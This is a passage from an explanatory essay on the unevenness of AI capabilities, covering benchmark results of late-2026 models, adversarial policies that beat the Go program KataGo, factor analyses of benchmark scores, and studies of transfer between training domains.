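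Kelly and colleagues' results don't show that people are more reliable than models, because they never asked a person to answer sixteen times. If the human raters, who scored 90.8%, made their errors at random, only about 21% of people would get sixteen answers in a row right. The true figure is probably higher, since some people are more careful than others, but it could easily be below the best model's 92.4%.

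About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%), though many miscounts were close to the right number. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model from another company put the share of visual errors at 72%. The share depends partly on the mix of questions, 58% of which included a picture.

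Extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon greatly with mathematics but barely with pictures. With a large allowance for reasoning before it answered, the model passed 97.5% of the mathematical families, against 55.1% with a small allowance. For the picture families, the figures were 69.9% and 66.8%. A likely explanation is that the model loses necessary detail when it first processes an image, and later reasoning cannot recover it.

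Another 8% of wrong answers came from solving a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a related weakness in earlier models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. Researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse when a problem included an irrelevant detail like this.

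According to the essay, one skill in a person often predicts similar skills, but this isn't true of AI. Evidence from Kelly and colleagues supports the claim about AI at the level of single questions. A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the same family. The claim may not hold for whole benchmarks, because models that do well on one may still tend to do well on others.

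Models from different companies tend to share their weak spots. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any trouble. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They rated about 19,500 benchmark questions for how much each one demands of abilities such as language, social cognition and keeping track of hidden objects, then estimated the abilities of six AI systems from the questions they got right. The estimates varied more between abilities than between model families. This suggests that a user can't fill the gaps in one company's model just by adding another company's. Few of the questions made very high demands, so the result covers ordinary competence rather than superhuman skill.

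### The Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI model Claude found the proof, with Alpöge guiding the approach. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks.

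In tests that Kelly and colleagues published four days later, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, got all sixteen answers right in only 62.4% of the picture families.

The contrast is real, but it also reflects a difference in scoring. A search for a proof needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one proof 99% of the time, and the checker will reject the failures. Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a different new result, which also passed a check in Lean. That failure didn't count against the later success. On the exam of easy questions, one wrong answer among sixteen fails the whole family.

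Scoring doesn't fully explain the best models' errors on easy questions, because they mostly make the same errors when they try again. But the models are also better in their weak areas than the most embarrassing examples suggest. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2% of the picture families under the strict rule, although its predecessor had done far worse on the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. The best systems of late 2026 are therefore mostly near the human level on short, simple tasks, with some odd lapses, and far above it in mathematics.

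### Weak spots inside one game

A system can also be uneven within a domain where it is superhuman on average. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a freely available program that plays Go far better than any person. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

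The second program was so poor at Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a chain of stones that looped around a small group of the program's own stones, then surrounding the loop. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the chain. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help during play.

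KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it rarely encountered positions that a sensible opponent would avoid. Its feedback was fast and exact, as the third view of expertise requires, but covered only the positions that came up. Its success against strong players was good evidence of how it would play in ordinary games, but not in positions it had rarely encountered.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to defend Go AIs by training them on the losing positions, training them over repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

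Most opponents don't search for a weakness in this way, so the losses are weak evidence of how KataGo would do in an ordinary tournament. They matter more where someone has a reason to search. For example, a person trying to defeat a system with superhuman negotiating skill might do better by looking for strange offers that it handles badly than by trying to negotiate well.

### Whether the gaps are closing

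As AI systems improve, their performance on their weakest tasks (the floor) could rise, and the gap between their weakest and strongest tasks (the spread) could shrink. The floor can rise while the spread grows, if a system improves more on its strongest tasks than on its weakest.

Kelly and colleagues' results allow a rough test because they cover successive models from three companies. The next table gives the percentage of families in which all sixteen answers were right.

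| Older and newer model | Mathematics | Pictures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5 to 98.3 | 73.9 to 90.2 | 18.6 to 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | 70.8 to 83.3 | 30.5 to 62.4 | 40.3 to 20.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon | 87.0 to 97.5 | 66.7 to 69.9 | 20.3 to 27.6 |

The score on pictures rose in all three pairs. It doubled between the two Claude models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this weakness is built into the technology. The other changes are less certain, because there were only 51 picture families and the margins of error are often 12 points or more in each direction.

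Whether the spread shrank depends on how we measure it. For OpenAI's models, the gap between the mathematical and picture families fell from 18.6 points to 8.1, but the ratio between their failure rates grew. The older model failed 7.5% of the mathematical families and 26.1% of the picture families, about 3.5 times the rate. The newer one failed 1.7% and 9.8%, nearly six times the rate. The gap in points had to narrow eventually, because a score already at 98% has almost no room to rise.

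That problem affects most of the evidence on this question. Easy questions have a maximum score, and so do the tests used for the jaggedness index. That index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between two generations of Gemini. Mathematics has no such limit, so a system could go from winning school contests to proving the Riemann hypothesis while its contest score might rise by only a question or two.

Task length is a better measure in this respect because it has no maximum. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares models by how long the tasks they can finish would take a person. GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 4 minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos on tasks of about 16 hours, which is 240 times as long. The length at which models succeed 80% of the time has stayed at about a fifth of the length at which they succeed half the time, so it grew about as fast,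 from roughly 48 seconds to a little over three hours.

People have a very different ratio. The tasks they finish 80% of the time are only about 4% as long as those they finish half the time, which means their success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the ratio would be 32%. A lower ratio means the risk per minute is smaller on longer tasks, perhaps because people notice their mistakes and recover.

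The difference becomes large on very long tasks. If success falls with task length along a Weibull curve, a standard choice for this kind of data, people would succeed about 21% of the time on tasks ten times as long as those they finish half the time. Models would succeed about 3% of the time on tasks ten times as long as those they finish half the time. Some of this difference may come from pooling people of different ability. The best will finish very long tasks and the worst will fail short ones, so the pooled success rate would decline slowly even if nobody were good at recovering from mistakes.

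Mineault and colleagues think the remaining gaps come from training data. Text and code record what people did, but they much less often record how people noticed that a plan was failing or decided to try another. They expect AI to stay weak at these skills until developers collect data on them, for example by recording people as they think aloud. Morris and colleagues also expect jaggedness to last, but they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to find and remove its own weaknesses.

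Mineault and colleagues find that the leading companies' own tests rarely cover these abilities either. If they are right, published benchmarks will tend to understate the unevenness. The researchers asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endings, each with a checkmate available in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces. Most of the failures came from the positions, some of which were impossible under the rules of chess. One page had already loaded a chess library that could have checked its positions.

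## Whether one general ability explains model scores

New AI models tend to beat their predecessors on many benchmarks at once. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for instance, included a table in which the model led on 19 tests. People who think ability is general can explain this as a rise in one capacity, while people who think skill stays in its domain, or depends on feedback, can explain it as the result of training on 19 kinds of task. Researchers have tried to find out which explanation is right by using the statistical methods that psychologists apply to human test scores.

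One of these methods is principal component analysis. The researcher starts with a table of scores and looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of what the first one missed, and so on. Here is an invented example with five models and three benchmarks:

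| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

In this table the first component gives the three tests equal weight, so it amounts to each model's average. The mean score on every test is 50, and the squared distances of the scores from 50 add up to 3,200. If we first replace each model's three scores with its average, the total is 3,000. One number per model therefore captures 3,000 ÷ 3,200, or 94%, of the variation. A second component, mathematics minus pictures, accounts for the other 6%. B and D score high on it, and A and E score low.

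### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the method to real scores from benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores each. The first component captures only about half of the variation. All the main benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights in it, from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The one-half figure is approximate because many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the scores of the five most similar models.

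The second component is much weaker, and barely larger than random numbers would produce. It gives high weights to tests of long tasks that a model carries out by itself, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The post's name for it is "Claudiness", because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

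In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using a different method. They gave each model a single capability number and used it to predict the model's scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing software and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model, and say they used one for simplicity.

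In a separate analysis of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that the better of two models on one test will also be better on the other about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.68, the figure is about 75%. So a mathematics test predicts which of two models will be better at coding nearly as well as it predicts which will be better on another mathematics test.

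### Models released years apart

Those correlations partly reflect when the models were released. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Among ten-year-olds, most of that correlation disappears. Epoch AI warns of the same problem with benchmarks that cover a long period. One of them measures how long a task models can complete, and its scores run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Two models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

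One remedy is to predict each model's score from its release date and analyse only the difference between its actual and predicted scores. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made a similar adjustment with 96 model versions and 12 benchmarks. The main dimension's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on this change is wide, from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Together, the two results suggest that release dates explain part of the main dimension's share, but not all of it.

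*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in model scores is mostly a stand-in for model size, meaning how many adjustable internal numbers a model has. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after an adjustment for size. Size therefore raises many scores together, but these results don't show whether a larger model has more of a single ability or just has room for more separate skills.

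### Two readings of the same scores

Epoch AI's post describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only improve the model by raising that ability. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and each takes different work to improve. Developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

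The table of five invented models fits both the deep and the contingent reading. On the deep reading, the models have general abilities of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and small differences in training data make some relatively better at mathematics and others at pictures. On the contingent reading, suppose that a million dollars of specialised training adds exactly one point on one benchmark and nothing on the others. The company behind model D has $180 million, and spends $65 million on mathematics, $60 million on coding and $55 million on pictures. The company behind model A has only $90 million to spend. The scores are exactly the same as on the deep reading, so the first component still captures 94% of the variation, even though no ability here helps with any other.

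AI has produced clear cases of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of text from the web, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is statistically weak, and it describes models from 2024 and 2025. Claude has since found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician guiding the approach, so that weakness did not last. This doesn't favour either reading, since Anthropic could have trained Claude on more mathematics or raised its general ability.

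Companies' spending is better evidence. Developers invest heavily in training material for particular industries, which would make little sense if a general ability would soon cover those industries. Epoch AI points out that this evidence is still inconclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve a model's performance on other tasks.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued for a century about what the correlations between human test scores mean. Charles Spearman attributed them to a common cause, the general factor. On this view, the factor is real in the way temperature is, and test scores rise and fall together as thermometers do when the temperature changes. But van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a factor may instead be like an economic index, which summarises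 the performance of many companies without causing it. They add that psychologists still don't agree on what the common cause would be.

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated processes and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25. If a person's score on a test is the sum of the processes it uses, the correlation between the tests is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between human tests as 0.45 to 0.50, so Thomson's theory can produce a realistic figure without any general ability. Edward Thorndike, who had explained transfer by shared elements, later proposed a similar theory.

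Critics of Thomson's theory object that some tests with little obvious in common correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. They also note that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest. It is unclear how robust the findings behind these objections are.

A third explanation is that abilities help one another to grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) borrows its equations from ecology. In a healthy lake, the water quality, the plants and the fish may all be good because each supports the others, and nobody would look for a single "lake factor" behind them. Similarly, a child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child to work out new words. In this model, growth stops when

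xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where xᵢ is the final level of ability *i*, Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much each point of ability *j* adds to it.

Suppose a child's reasoning would reach 105 on its own and vocabulary 60, but each adds a quarter of its own level to the other. Reasoning then settles at 128 and vocabulary at 92, because 128 = 105 + 92/4 and 92 = 60 + 128/4. If the two unaided levels vary equally and are uncorrelated across children, the final levels will still correlate at 0.47.

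With more abilities, weaker links are enough. If there are 16 abilities and each point of one adds a twentieth of a point to each of the others, the correlations are about 0.5. But the links also imply some transfer. If something else, such as training, raised one ability, each of the other 15 would eventually gain about a sixth as much. The pooled training studies found no such spillover, although the courses may have been too short for it to build up.

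Van der Maas and Kan's group showed in the 2017 paper that when all the links are equally strong, this model implies exactly the same correlations as a single common cause with an equal effect on every test. Giving more tests of that kind on one occasion could never separate the two explanations, but following people over time might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the same tests again about 18 months later. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, as one would expect if the abilities help each other.

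*Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) gives evidence against mutualism, the theory that the general factor arises because abilities help one another develop. If the theory is right, the factor should get stronger as children grow up. In data on 5,200 people, it strengthened only slightly up to the age of ten, and much of that rise may have come from differences in the number of tests at each age. Supporters of mutualism dispute that it makes this prediction.

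All three explanations could apply to AI. A model might have one underlying capacity. Benchmarks might share small components, such as understanding instructions and doing simple arithmetic. Or learning to code might make a model better at mathematics, and vice versa. The contingent reading adds a fourth possibility, that the common cause is the developer's budget rather than anything inside the model. Similarly, a family that hires a tutor for every subject could raise a child's scores in all of them.

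### One factor or several

Most studies of language models use factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis that is meant to separate what tests share from what is specific to each. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three moderately correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. This is hard to explain with a single ability, because a change in that ability should move both scores in the same direction. But the sample was small, and training a model to answer questions has a direct effect on how it predicts ordinary text.

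Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, well above the human figure. One reason may be that models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less random error. Another is that the tests were fairly alike. All used text, and none measured spatial ability.

Later studies mostly report one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that this factor explained so much of the variation in model scores that many popular benchmarks must be measuring the same thing.

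| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% |

The percentages come from somewhat different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for when to stop counting. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found a small set of skill-like factors, eight by Zhu's count.

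Zhu avoided the counting problem by hiding the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicting them from the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the plain average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and a summary with three factors accounted for 81%. Under a different family of statistical methods, which predicted less well overall, the single number did better than the three factors. A single number therefore explains most of the variation in these scores, but it probably misses a little structure.

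*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar result for 45 models that read documents. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66. Among models of equal general ability, it was only 0.09, though tasks of the same type still had a correlation of 0.38.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening as companies specialise. The first component captured 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. With so few models, one or two unusual ones could produce the whole difference.

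He also finds that once the first component is removed, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of trade-offs between abilities. But the arithmetic makes such a result almost inevitable. When the tests have nearly equal weights, removing the first component is like subtracting each model's average score, which leaves remainders that add up to zero for each model. With five tests that vary equally, the average correlation between the remainders is then −0.25, whether or not abilities trade off. The correlations between particular pairs may still be informative. For example, competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated.

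### Why uneven models can share a general factor

Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, because the two claims concern different comparisons. The underlying capabilities are factors that describe how models differ from one another, while jaggedness, as used here, describes how a model's profile differs from a person's. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate how much each test question demands of 18 separate abilities, argue instead that the two claims are inconsistent.

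Suppose the picture test in the invented table had been much harder for AI, and every model scored 30 points lower on it. Model E would then score 65 in mathematics, 70 in coding and 45 on pictures. If people average 60 on all three tests, E would be better than people at mathematics and coding but clearly worse at pictures. The first component would still capture 94% of the variation, because subtracting the same amount from every model's picture score doesn't change the differences between models.

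The ADeLe Team explain that if every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability contributes nothing to the differences between them and cannot show up as a factor. For instance, most of the models in the exam of easy questions failed the same spatial problem, and factor analysis would barely detect such a widespread weakness.

So the general factor supports a fairly modest inference. A model that is well ahead of its rivals in mathematics is probably ahead of them in negotiation too, if negotiation is one of the correlated skills. To conclude that it negotiates better than people, we would also need to know how far current models are from the human level. The inference is weaker for a system trained very differently from the models in the data, such as one built only to prove theorems.

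### What would separate the readings

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that was not in their training data. If one general ability underlies the scores (the "deep" world), the models with the most general capability should still score highest. If scores instead depend on which skills developers have invested in (the "contingent" world), the ranking should have little to do with the models' other scores, because no developer has invested in this skill.

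Such a test is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what companies have put in their training data. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which could make unusual tests look like stronger evidence against the deep reading than they are. One candidate is EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July. It uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience, and they struggle with it. Low scores fit both readings, since a general ability could be too weak for the game. It would be better evidence against the deep reading if models from the same few months ranked in a quite different order on EBR-bench than on other benchmarks.

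Another test is whether a field keeps improving after developers stop paying for training in it but continue to improve their models at other things. Progress in that field should soon slow if the contingent reading is right, and continue along with the rest if the deep reading is right. Companies rarely publish such details, but a researcher can create the same situation by training a model in one domain alone and measuring how its performance changes in others.

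## Whether training in one domain improves AI in others

Researchers can train an AI model in one domain and measure how its performance changes in another, as they do with people. They can also train identical copies of a model, each in a different domain, which is impossible with people.

The main flaw in this design is that B is rarely new to a language model, which has already read a great deal of code, science and conversation before the experiment starts. If a model gets better at coding after training on mathematics, the mathematics may have taught it something useful for code, or the training may have brought out coding skill it already had. The second case is like that of a pupil who has studied Chinese for years but leaves the harder test questions blank. An algebra course that got the pupil into the habit of attempting every question would raise their Chinese score without teaching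 them any Chinese.

The three main ways developers train language models are pretraining on a huge body of text, fine-tuning on example answers for the model to imitate, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### The same mathematics taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on mathematics alone. They fine-tuned one copy on worked solutions from a larger model and trained another by reinforcement learning, giving it only the problems and a mark for each answer. The table gives the average percentage score on four tests of each kind.

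| Tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies learned mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy lost more than half of its score on the tasks that need little reasoning. The other copy improved in all three groups of tasks.

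The 21-point gain in other reasoning is probably overstated, because much of it comes from a single planning test. The model scored 10.7% on that test before reinforcement learning and 65.4% after. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same model before reinforcement learning. With that figure, the gain across the whole group of tests would be about 10 points. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, so it may know an answer but fail to present it in the form the marking program requires, a problem that training on almost any subject could fix.

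### Pretraining

Ordinary text covers so many domains that researchers can hardly exclude one from pretraining. Some have instead trained new networks first on artificial data with no language. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), networks trained first on abstract data generated by simple rules later learned natural language, code and informal mathematics faster and better than networks without that initial training.

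*PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for computer programs that generate useful practice material for a new network. Some programs were chosen because they helped with planning puzzles, such as pushing boxes around a warehouse. These programs prepared networks for four collections of ordinary text about as well as programs chosen for those collections did. The puzzles and the text share no subject matter, so this is far transfer by Gobet and Sala's definition. The shared element may be something very basic, such as keeping track of what came earlier in a sequence.

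In these experiments, the networks then trained in B before the researchers tested them, so the results show that practice in A made B easier to learn. Most of the human training studies would have missed this kind of benefit.

A small amount of pretraining on general text also seems to help AI learn specialised skills. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) gave new networks less than a thousandth of the usual pretraining, then fine-tuned them on mathematics or code. A network with seven billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) scored 42.9% on a coding test with no pretraining, 50.2% with brief pretraining and 56.0% with full pretraining. In most cases, brief pretraining closed between 25% and 84% of the gap between no pretraining and full pretraining, but the smallest networks did worse with brief pretraining than with none.

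Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports on 14 snapshots of one model, saved at different points in pretraining and then trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The snapshots that were better at predicting text ended up better at mathematics. However, 70% of the pretraining text was mathematical, so this is mostly evidence that a model benefits from reading about a subject before practising it.

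### Fine-tuning on example answers

Hassid and colleagues' experiment also offers a way around the main flaw, because a network that starts from nothing and sees only mathematics cannot have learned to code earlier. They trained networks of several sizes on about 3.2 million mathematical questions with answers, or on 2.6 million about code. Without any pretraining, the largest network trained on code solved 51% of the problems on a competitive programming test, compared with 60% for a fully pretrained one. But the networks trained from nothing on one subject did badly at the other.

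This test is too strict to show much about transfer, since a network never trained on code cannot write a program, however well it reasons. The pretrained models are more informative because their pretraining covered both subjects. Hassid and colleagues found that these models also did badly in the domain they weren't fine-tuned on.

Fine-tuning a model in one domain can make it much worse in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on worked mathematics problems. Qwen's score on a coding test fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and Gemma's from 30.5% to 8.9%. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics.

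At least some of these losses probably come from how the model presents its answers. The fine-tuned Qwen model's score fell from 42.2% to 0% on one science test but rose from 42.4% to 56.1% on another with graduate-level questions. A loss of scientific knowledge should have lowered both scores.

It also matters whose answers the model imitates. The worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, which may be why the damage to Gemma was more widespread. *ROSS* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers to mathematical problems. All its measured scores in other domains rose, and on three tests of coding and instruction following they rose further when it imitated all of its own correct answers. So fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't have to damage other skills, and much of the harm in the earlier experiments may have come from imitating another model.

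Another possible case of far transfer comes from *D-COT* (2026). Its training examples covered subjects such as cybersecurity and supply chains, with labels marking when to gather facts, explore and calculate. The model then did better on graduate-level science questions, although they had almost no content in common with the training examples. The paper attributes this to the model learning to stop going back over an answer it had already found. That habit would be useful in any subject, much like Be.'s habit of allowing for low guesses in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment.

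A model fine-tuned on another model's answers can pick up skills that the training questions don't cover. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that student models improved at mathematics after training only on questions about code or science. The teacher model that corrected their answers was good at mathematics, and the students picked up some of its skill. Judged by the questions alone, the improvement would look like transfer from code or science to mathematics.

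### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained separate copies of two Qwen models on each of six domains, using 3,000 problems per domain. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a short program does without running it) hardly improved unless the model was trained on those tasks.

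Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The models had read a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice could bring out skill they already had. They had seen much less of the other three domains. If this is right, many of the gains in B come from the flaw described above, and transfer of new skill is rarer than it looks.

Later results complicate that division. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used the same six kinds of domain and gave each copy the same amount of training. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. The transfer from tables could come from the need to track many values exactly in both tables and programs, though this is an explanation after the fact.

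Mathematics was among the least useful domains to train on in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but it was the most useful of four in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). In that paper, trained models outperformed the untrained model in nine of twelve combinations of training and test domain. The two papers tested different sets of domains, so both rankings could be right, and there may be no single best domain for training reasoning in general.

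Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so the gains they found are less likely to come from learning to present answers properly. Training on mathematics raised scores on graduate-level science questions by about five points, close to the gain from training on science itself. Training a model to follow detailed instructions lowered the smaller model's score on using software tools by 9.8 points. Training in either instruction following or tool use changed scores in mathematics, science and code by no more than two points.

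The same training can also affect models differently. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics as well as fine-tuning. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four, and on eight tests one model improved while the other got worse. But Gemma gained only about two points in mathematics, compared with 12 for Qwen, so it had little new skill to transfer.

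#### A fairer comparison group

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide an AI equivalent of the active control groups in the music studies. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 5,000 mathematical problems and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A separate model, trained on people's preferences, scored the chat replies.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
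|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, mixed difficulty | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics, hard competition | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Code, first test | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Code, second test | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| Quality of conversation | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Most of the improvement in coding had little to do with mathematics, because training on chat produced most of the same gain. On the first coding test, the model trained on mathematics scored 24.4 points higher than the untrained model but only 0.6 points higher than the copy trained on chat. On the second, it scored 17.0 points higher than the untrained model and 4.7 points higher than the chat-trained copy.

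On the easier mathematical test, training on chat also helped as much as training on mathematics. The most natural explanation is that either kind of practice brought out abilities the model already had. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains in mathematics came from fewer reasoning mistakes rather than better formatting. Practice may have taught the model to work through a problem more carefully, which would help in many domains. The chat requests covered many subjects, so some direct practice in code could also have contributed.

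#### New skill or more reliable skill

One way to test whether training taught a model something new is to give the trained and untrained versions many tries at each problem. If the untrained version eventually solves every problem the trained one can, the training has mainly made success more frequent.

On the 2024 papers of a hard American school contest, mathematical training raised the Qwen model's success rate on a single try from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 tries, however, the model without this training solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues. The gap is only two problems, because the contest has 30, but the training did not increase the number of problems the model could solve.

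The results on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, are better evidence of new skill. The untrained Qwen model solved 34% of these puzzles within 1,024 tries, and the copy trained on mathematics solved 51%. Gemma's figure rose from 16% to 30%. Training on mathematics apparently let both models find solutions that they could not find before, or found only extremely rarely.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both gains and losses in other domains by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Suppose that an untrained model facing a new kind of problem uses algebra 50% of the time, checks cases one by one 30% of the time, and draws a diagram 20% of the time. Training on mathematics strengthens the first two strategies in proportion and eliminates the third, so the model now uses algebra 62.5% of the time and checks cases 37.5% of the time. Success rises from 30% to 37.5% if only checking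 cases solves the new problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only a diagram does.

Real training is less extreme, but when the researchers sorted the Qwen model's answers by strategy, they found an average of 2.66 strategies per question after training, down from 3.24 before. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question.

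### Near and far transfer in models

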